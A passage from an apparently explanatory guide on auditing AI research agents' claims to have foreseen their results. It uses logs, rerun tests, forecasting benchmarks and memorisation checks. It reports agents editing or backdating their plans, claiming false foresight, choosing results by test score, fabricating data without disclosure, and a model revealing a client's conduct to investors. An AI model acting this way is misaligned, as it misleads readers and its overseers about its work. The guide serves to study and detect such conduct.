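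Economists call a detailed preregistration a pre-analysis plan. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*, a September 2026 US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Clemens and Mahajan, is about using AI tools to check whether papers followed such plans. Auditing a research agent is a similar problem, except that the plan's date may be in doubt. A human team has usually deposited its plan in a public registry, so the auditor can rely on the date, but an agent's plan may be a file in its own working folder.

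Any fault in the registration given to a comparison tool carries over into the tool's result. Given the 14:05 version of the plan, the tool would correctly report that the data-filter agent had followed its plan. Before running the comparison, the auditor therefore has to establish that the registration is genuine and predates first access.

An auditor who starts from the report can find claims that were never in the plan, but not predictions that the report omits, so it also helps to start from the plan and check it against the report. *Research-grade AI*, from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, describes a three-year project that collected data on how completely economists report the results for their preregistered hypotheses. For an agent, the simplest method is to number the predictions in the plan and require the report to give a result for each number.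 A program can then list any predictions that have no result.

### How much the logs help

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much better an audit works when the auditor has the logs and code as well as the paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that do machine-learning research and write it up. To make sure that neither system knew the answers from its training, they invented a task in which the system had to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

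Luo and colleagues looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable test sets, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance metrics, and running several experiments but reporting the one with the best test result. The last, which they call post-hoc selection bias, is the kind of selective reporting that implies foresight.

They tested for it by giving each system's selection mechanism five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on their training and validation scores. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best test result. A sound mechanism would ignore the change, because researchers are supposed to keep test results out of such choices. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

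For the audit, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare or absent, they planted it by hand and changed the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
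| Faulty projects flagged, all four faults | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged, all four faults | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Projects with post-hoc selection flagged | 32% | 67% |
| Projects without post-hoc selection flagged | 25% | 27% |

With half the projects faulty, tossing a coin would give 50% correct verdicts, so the paper alone was nearly useless. The logs and code made a large difference, but they left a lot of false alarms. Suppose that one project in ten contains post-hoc selection. Then the share of flags that are right is

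$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.67}{0.1 \times 0.67 + 0.9 \times 0.27} \approx 0.22$$

with the logs and code, compared with about 0.12 from the paper alone. A flag from this auditor is a reason to open the log, and far too weak to justify an accusation.

An auditor can also use logs to correct a mistaken suspicion. Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the test data, so a method without access to the test answers should have reached at most 70% or 80% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs, which suggested that it had cheated by using the test answers. The logs showed that it had instead often used a small sample of the data or made up its own data set, and it did not always disclose this in its paper.

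In May 2026 the journal *Science* ran a news story about research tools that break the rules of research integrity. The story covers the same study as Luo and colleagues' paper, so it is not independent confirmation. A Chinese translation of the story, Jones's *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (2026), describes a talk by Shah about the same two systems, coloured shapes and test, in which a system had to choose four of 20 data sets. Jones dates the preprint to 20 December 2025, when the second version of the paper came out. The first version had appeared in September.

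Jones puts the accuracy of the audit with full logs at about 80%, but the paper reports 74.0% overall and 80.0% for data leakage alone. The news story is also blunter about the made-up data, calling it fabrication, and adds that it could happen when one part of a system lost data while passing work to another. Shah called this completely unexpected. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, agreed that reviewing only the text of a paper is no longer enough for AI-generated research.

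The auditor in this study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is an old model, and newer ones are much better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark of errors in policy-evaluation papers. The best models found five in six of the errors by February 2026, up from about 30% for the first reasoning models eighteen months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with a single error. A current model would therefore probably do much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same logs, and perhaps on the papers alone if the fault left some trace in the text. A false "as we hypothesized" may leave no trace, because the sentence reads the same whether or not it is true, so auditors still need the logs, and better models make those logs more useful.

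Auditors often have no logs to read. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 runnable research systems. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code with every AI-generated paper. For foresight claims, the submission should also include every version of the plan, because the final plan and code can be accurate without showing the order of events.

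### Disclosed and hidden weaknesses

An audit should reward an agent for admitting that an idea came late, because otherwise the agent gains nothing by being honest. An experiment with a large community of agents shows how easily a reviewer can get this wrong.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 research agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The journal's referees, also agents, read only the text of each submission. The journal's editor said that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation.

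The two rates, 69% and 63%, are so close that an objection from these referees is almost no evidence that a draft still has the flaw. An auditor that reacts to any mention of a late hypothesis would behave the same way. It would flag "we thought of this explanation after seeing the results", which is what the data-filter agent should have written.

A simple test can expose this problem before an auditor is used. The auditor reads several reports with known false claims of foresight, along with corrected versions that label the late ideas as exploratory, without being told which is which. It should flag the originals and pass the corrected versions. Both results matter, because an auditor that flags everything would also catch every original.

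A guest editor made the referees' criticisms more useful by writing scripts to test 276 of them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but about half of the major criticisms did not change the conclusion. In a foresight audit, the equivalent test is to open the message that supposedly contains the early prediction and check its place in the log.

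Reading the code also worked better than reading the text. When a credit outage stopped the journal's referees, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a gap between code and claim in each one within 15 minutes. One submission claimed that a model had discovered certain functions that the prompt had already given it. This false claim of discovery closely resembles a false claim of foresight. No one could have found the error from the text alone, because it lay in what the model had been shown beforehand.

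### Choosing a remedy

A finding can be true even if the claim to have foreseen it is contradicted. In the data-filter case, the filter did hurt the two large models. The correction the report needs depends on how much of it relies on the false claim.

If the results are sound and the report is wrong only about when the agent had the idea, the agent can relabel the idea as exploratory. The corrected passage might read: "We predicted that filtering would reduce error at every model size. It reduced error for the two smaller models but increased it for the two larger ones. After seeing these results, we suspected that the filter removes variety that large models need. We have not tested this." The correction replaces one sentence with four so that readers learn about the failed prediction as well as the new idea.

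*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe the AI models they test, gives an example of such disclosure in a finished paper. One section lists every departure from the preregistered plan. The researchers had intended to adjust one analysis for author affiliation and publication type, but their final data contained neither. The plan covered only abstracts, and after registering it they also analyzed the full text of 4,766 papers. They presented the full-text figures as secondary to the abstract analysis.

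Some claims need more correction than a new label. A report that exaggerates the agent's confidence should quote the agent's original wording or probability, and one that omits failed predictions should add all of them. If the report treats one of twenty comparisons as the only planned one, the laboratory also has to redo the statistics, because the threshold for a single test no longer applies. For an edited plan, the laboratory should restore the 09:12 text and keep the 14:05 text below it as a dated amendment, because deleting the edited version would remove more of the history.

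A rerun on new data makes sense if people intend to rely on the explanation. Retraining the same four model sizes with different random numbers would show whether the pattern was a fluke, but the agent built its explanation to fit that pattern, so almost any rival explanation would pass the same test. A better test is to register a prediction for a fifth, larger model, or for a random cut that removes as many pages as the filter does. If lost variety is what hurts large models, the filter should do more harm than a random cut that leaves more variety. For studies of language models, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes the protocol described earlier, in which the next eligible model released provides the new data.

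Withdrawal is the right remedy for a document whose only value was its date, such as the backdated registration in Dong's project. Withdrawing a whole paper is appropriate if little remains after the fault is removed. In the community of 936 agents, the editor's warning about the three submissions led another agent to audit its own paper. The agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

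Agents can do much of this work themselves if they are not penalized for honesty. In the first laboratory to join that community, almost a third of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own unpublished work, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours. After a rule change there, negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Across the whole community, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. There was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the credit rule contributed.

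The auditor should repeat all six steps on the corrected report, because an agent that knows which sentence failed may remove only that sentence and leave the same claim in the abstract or a figure caption. The laboratory should then publish the correction with the original report and the verdicts, so that readers of the original can see what changed.

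## Testing whether the agent could have predicted the result

Even a complete transcript may not settle whether an agent foresaw a result. For example, the agent may have sent only tool calls, leaving no record of what it expected. A registered prediction can also be doubtful, because it may have come true by luck or because the model had seen the result in training. To test whether the agent could have predicted the result in these cases, an auditor can restore a copy of it to the point just before first access and ask the copy what the result will be.

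### The rerun test

The test has five steps:

1. Copy the run's messages and files as they stood just before first access. Disconnect the copy from the internet and from anything written later.
2. Load the copy into the same version of the model, with the same settings.
3. Ask for a prediction without hinting at the result. "What will the filter do to error at each of the four model sizes?" is neutral. "Could the filter hurt the larger models?" gives the answer away.
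4. Repeat this many times, always from the same starting point.
5. Count how many answers match the reported finding, using a rule fixed before anyone reads the answers.

Suppose an auditor does this 50 times for the data-filter agent, and four answers say that the filter will help the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. The rate is $\hat p = 4/50 = 8\%$. With $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval gives

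$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 3\% \text{ to } 19\%.$$

This does not support the claim "we expected this". Even at the top of the interval, the model would predict a different pattern four times out of five. Random guessing among the sixteen possible patterns would pick this one 6% of the time, so the copies did hardly better than chance.

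The auditor should also ask each copy to divide 100% probability among the sixteen patterns. A model might give the reported pattern a 30% chance but never name it, because it gives "helps at every size" a higher chance and always names the most likely pattern. A 30% chance would support a weaker claim, such as "we thought this might happen".

A low rate does not prove that the agent is lying, because this run may have been one of the few that made the prediction. Let $r$ be the rate from the rerun test and $f$ the share of agents that claim foresight when they had predicted something else. If agents that did make the prediction always say so, the probability that a claim is true is

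$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)f}.$$

With $r = 8\%$, this probability is about 30% if $f$ is 20%, and 63% if $f$ is 5%. With $r = 90\%$ and $f = 20\%$, it is 98%. So when $r$ is high, the claim is believable even from a fairly unreliable agent, but when $r$ is low, its credibility depends on the agent's honesty.

Nobody has measured $f$ in general, but the auditor can estimate it for one agent by running a small version of the missing experiment described earlier. Copies of the agent receive a made-up result that contradicts their prediction, then write a report. If many of them still write "as we hypothesized", the phrase in the original report is very weak evidence that the agent predicted its result.

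The test is also useful when a dated prediction exists. If the agent registered the correct pattern but only two of 50 copies name it, the claim of foresight is still true because the prediction came first. But the agent was probably lucky, and readers should not expect its next prediction to be as good.

### What can go wrong with a rerun

No published study has validated the rerun test for foresight claims. The most similar studies investigate why a model did something. In an Alignment Forum post, Aditya and Gerson describe asking the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email. While doing so, the model discovered that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority, and it disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. When they removed the ethical concerns from the documents, the share fell to 35%. This was the largest effect of any single change, although ethics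 was not the reason the model cited most often. They consider such altered reruns by far their most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives, and they found the model's own explanations hard to interpret alone. Their work supports rerunning as a method, but they did not test what a model had expected.

The test measures what the model tends to predict from a given starting point, but the original run may have differed. More samples give a more precise estimate of that tendency but no more information about the original run. A written record from the run therefore takes precedence over the test. The data-filter agent predicted gains at every size in its plan, so "as we hypothesized" would be false even if all 50 copies predicted the right pattern.

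The settings used to run the model can greatly affect the test's result. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured how much stating the date changes a model's economic forecasts. For one open-weight model, the effect was 19.3 percentage points with the weights stored at one numerical precision and 5.6 points at another. Jia also found that some providers turn on web search by default, which would let a copy look up the published result. A newer version of the model may have trained on the agent's report, and companies retire old versions, so it is best to run the test soon after the project ends.

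The copy also needs everything the agent knew, especially the results of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could predict how much various changes would improve AI systems. Giving the model records of past experiments on the same system raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77 (1 is a perfect ranking). In one of the five settings, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.89. A copy without the agent's pilot results could easily miss a finding that the agent had good reason to expect. An outsider may be unable to restore the full context if the provider keeps the model's reasoning private.

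The result of the test can also depend on what counts as a match. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents propose experiments and set a success threshold for each. On one question, three agents predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and succeeded, while a fourth predicted at least 8 and failed. Reviewers read all four results as supporting the same hypothesis. Before a rerun test, the auditor should decide whether a prediction must match the size of the result or only its direction.

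### Why the agent cannot simply disregard the result

It would be easier to ask the original agent what it would have predicted without seeing the result, but models can be bad at answering as if they didn't know something. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small open-weight model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and others left them out. They compared each model's log-odds of answering "yes" with and without this information.

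Mentioning race and gender shifted the log-odds of GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 in one direction or the other, a factor of about 47 in the odds. When the researchers told the model to answer as if it did not know race and gender, the average gap from the answer it gave without seeing them grew to 9.24, a factor of about 10,000. The instruction reduced the model's average favoritism toward some groups, but it moved individual answers further from those the model gave without the information. Showing the model a version of the text without race and gender, after it had read the full one, still left a gap of 7.25.

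Asking a fresh copy worked much better. When the researchers gave the model an answer from a copy that had seen only the redacted text, the model mostly adopted that answer. However, when GPT-4.1 wrote the redacted text itself, it left in gendered pronouns 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the instruction. An agent that prepares its own rerun might also leave in a hint of the result, so a program should cut the transcript instead.

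Christian and Mazor did not test research results, and both models they used are old. The newer models in Jhang's hindsight experiment handled a similar instruction well. But other evidence also favors using a model that has never seen the result over telling one to ignore it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests nine models on 470 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, telling them to use only what they knew before a certain date. According to Jia's summary, a 52% performance gap remained between pretended and true ignorance. An auditor who uses a copy that has never seen the result does not have to rely on the model's ability to pretend.

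### How often models foresee research results

A rerun test checks only one finding. If an agent has a long record of claimed successes, the auditor can also compare that record with how accurately models generally predict research results.

Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

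where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that the filter will help the largest model. If it helps, the score for that forecast is $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$, and if it doesn't, the score is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Kanke's study most closely resembles the work of a research agent. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, and gave a probability that each would pass its threshold. Other agents then attempted all of them, so nobody could drop the failures. Only 37% passed. The models showed some foresight, but not much. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that always gave the pass rate from the other papers.

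In Kanke's study, a fresh copy of the same model predicted the results about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments, though it saw only the paper and the registered experiments. Wang and colleagues' finding that context helps may differ because Kanke's agents had no results from similar experiments to draw on, and because their registrations had to include enough detail for another agent to run the experiment.

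Pass rates also depend on how ambitious the prediction is. Among experiments that auditors judged sound, 25% of those by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, compared with 52% of those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models usually required the lower end of a confidence interval, or a similar bound, to clear the threshold, which is harder than getting the average past it. An agent may therefore have a lower pass rate only because it makes bolder predictions.

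Models predict the direction of a change better than its size. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. The models got the direction right for between 69% and 82% of the changes, but they underestimated the size of large ones. Even for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, an actual change of two standard deviations corresponded to a predicted change of only about 1.2. A claim to have foreseen the exact size of a large effect therefore deserves more scrutiny than a claim to have foreseen only its direction. Accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions shared 81% of their variance with the actual outcomes on one task and 2% on another.

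Accuracy is lower in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked about the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts knew which of their predictions to trust, since their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that, in mid-2025, leading models without special training did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas.

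The evidence is less clear for the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the belief-tracking system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent's starting beliefs did little to predict which hypotheses would survive. In a study of crystal structures, for example, one hypothesis started at 45% and rose to 83%, while another started at 50% and fell to 14%. However, every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. The researchers suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested its favorites hard enough. Because the agent judged its own evidence, we cannot tell from the records which explanation is right. A better sign of foresight is that the agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

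Yang and Shi's preregistered study of November 2026 avoided this problem by checking every claim against published tables of results. Only 11% of possible claims were true in one table and 14% in the other, but when Yang and Shi asked a model for ten hypotheses, 69% to 90% were true, depending on the model and the table. The models could choose what to claim, so they favored claims to which they assigned a high probability. With instructions tuned to make hypotheses sound novel and good to an AI judge, the share of true claims fell to between 26% and 43%.

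| Study | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kanke | An agent's experiment passes the threshold the agent set | 37% |
| Bansal and colleagues | The model predicts whether a change will help or hurt | 69–82% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The model answers a question about a natural-science experiment | 14–26% |
| Yang and Shi, simple request | A claim of the model's choice is true | 69–90% |
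| Yang and Shi, tuned for an AI judge | A claim of the model's choice is true | 26–43% |

### When a record looks too good

Suppose an agent's last 20 reports each name one main prediction, and 18 of these supposedly came true. If the predictions were like those in Kanke's study, with a 37% chance each, the probability of 18 or more successes would be

$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.37^{k}\,0.63^{20-k} \approx 0.0000014,$$

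or about one in 700,000. If the agent had only predicted directions, and was right 82% of the time like the best model in Bansal and colleagues' study, the probability would be 27%. The same record is nearly impossible in one case and unremarkable in the other, so the auditor first has to work out what kind of predictions the agent claims to have made.

Both calculations assume that the projects are independent. Twenty experiments on the same filter may succeed or fail together, which makes an extreme record more likely. Published rates may also come from easier or harder work than the agent's. The auditor can get a better comparison by applying the rerun test to all 20 projects. If copies of the agent usually predict the result in only seven of them, a claim to have predicted 18 needs an explanation.

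An agent with a suspicious total of correct predictions may have backdated some, revealed only the successful ones, or chosen very safe ones. The total doesn't identify which claims are false, but it is a reason to audit the individual reports, starting with the surprising results that the agent says it foresaw.

A genuine record of successful predictions shows what an agent expected, but those predictions may have had little to do with how it found its result. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that wrote down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each change to a program, then compared them with the result. The agent produced a program for finding patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. But when Smith removed parts of this procedure in preregistered tests, the results were hardly worse. A version given only the problem, the interface and the last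 attempt did best.

### Prediction or recall

A model may "predict" a result because the result was in its training data. Every copy of the model was trained on the same data, so a rerun test cannot detect this, and even 50 correct answers out of 50 could be recall.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test for this problem in financial forecasting. They give a model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can also answer "unknown". With no news to reason from, any confident answer has to come from training. They add up the probabilities the model gives to the two directions:

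$$\text{lookahead propensity} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}.$$

In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and that date, Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If someone showed this model the news of the loan and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would not show that the model had predicted the rise from the news. Across all companies, the average propensity fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when the model's training data ended.

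Gao and colleagues then tested whether memory improved the model's forecasts. They had it forecast share prices from news headlines and found that its forecasts matched prices more closely for the companies and dates it recalled more strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in lookahead propensity strengthened the link between forecast and price by about 32%. For forecasts of companies' investment spending, the link strengthened by 12%. Neither effect was statistically significant for dates after the training data ended, as expected if memory was the cause.

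Jia's *HindsightBench* tests whether a date alone can trigger this kind of knowledge. Fifteen models received monthly snapshots of US economic data, as published at the time, and proposed hypotheses about what would happen next. Jia showed them the data with the date and other identifying details, with the date alone, with neither, and with a false date. The main measure was how much more pessimistic the models were about crisis months, such as late 2008, than about calm years.

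Stating the date widened this difference in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three older models where Jia could measure it. When the stated date was false, the pessimism tended to follow it rather than the data. Removing the date is not always enough. For GPT-5.4 mini, other identifying details accounted for more than half of the effect.

Jia also asked the models to recall outcomes given only a date, and estimated when each model's usable memory ended. For the twelve models that could recall outcomes this way, the estimates ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Of the seven with an official training cutoff, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before it, one stopped at it, and one continued for a month after it. To be safe, an auditor should count a result as new to a model only if it became public after both the official cutoff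 and the measured one.

Gao and colleagues test for memory by checking whether forecasts improve with recall, but when Jia adapted their test, the effect was positive for one model and negative for another. The absence of a positive effect therefore does not rule out that a model relied on memory.

Models often forecast much worse when they can't recall the outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models on prediction-market questions from before and after their training cutoffs. On the later questions, without internet access, the leading models barely beat a forecaster that always gave the average frequency. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) also scores the two periods separately, because a good Brier score on questions from before the cutoff may only show that the model remembers the outcomes.

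The same problem affects some of the evidence on research foresight. Bansal and colleagues took their tasks from past public competitions, and Yang and Shi cannot rule out that their models had seen the published tables. Kanke used papers first released in August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work that a model could have memorized.

An auditor can adapt the recall question to a research result. If an agent claims to have predicted how a known method performs on a public benchmark, the auditor gives a fresh copy of the model only the names of the method and the benchmark, and asks it for the result or "unknown". If the copy gives the right figure, the agent's prediction is no evidence of foresight. A few correct guesses about the direction of a result are much weaker evidence that the model already knew it, so the auditor should include results published after the model's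 training cutoff to see how often it guesses right.

In the data-filter example, the agent trained new models, so it cannot have memorized their error figures. But it may have read that heavy filtering hurt large models in an earlier experiment. The agent can legitimately use that knowledge to predict a new result, provided it made the prediction before first access. The report should still cite the earlier work so that readers don't credit the agent with an original idea.
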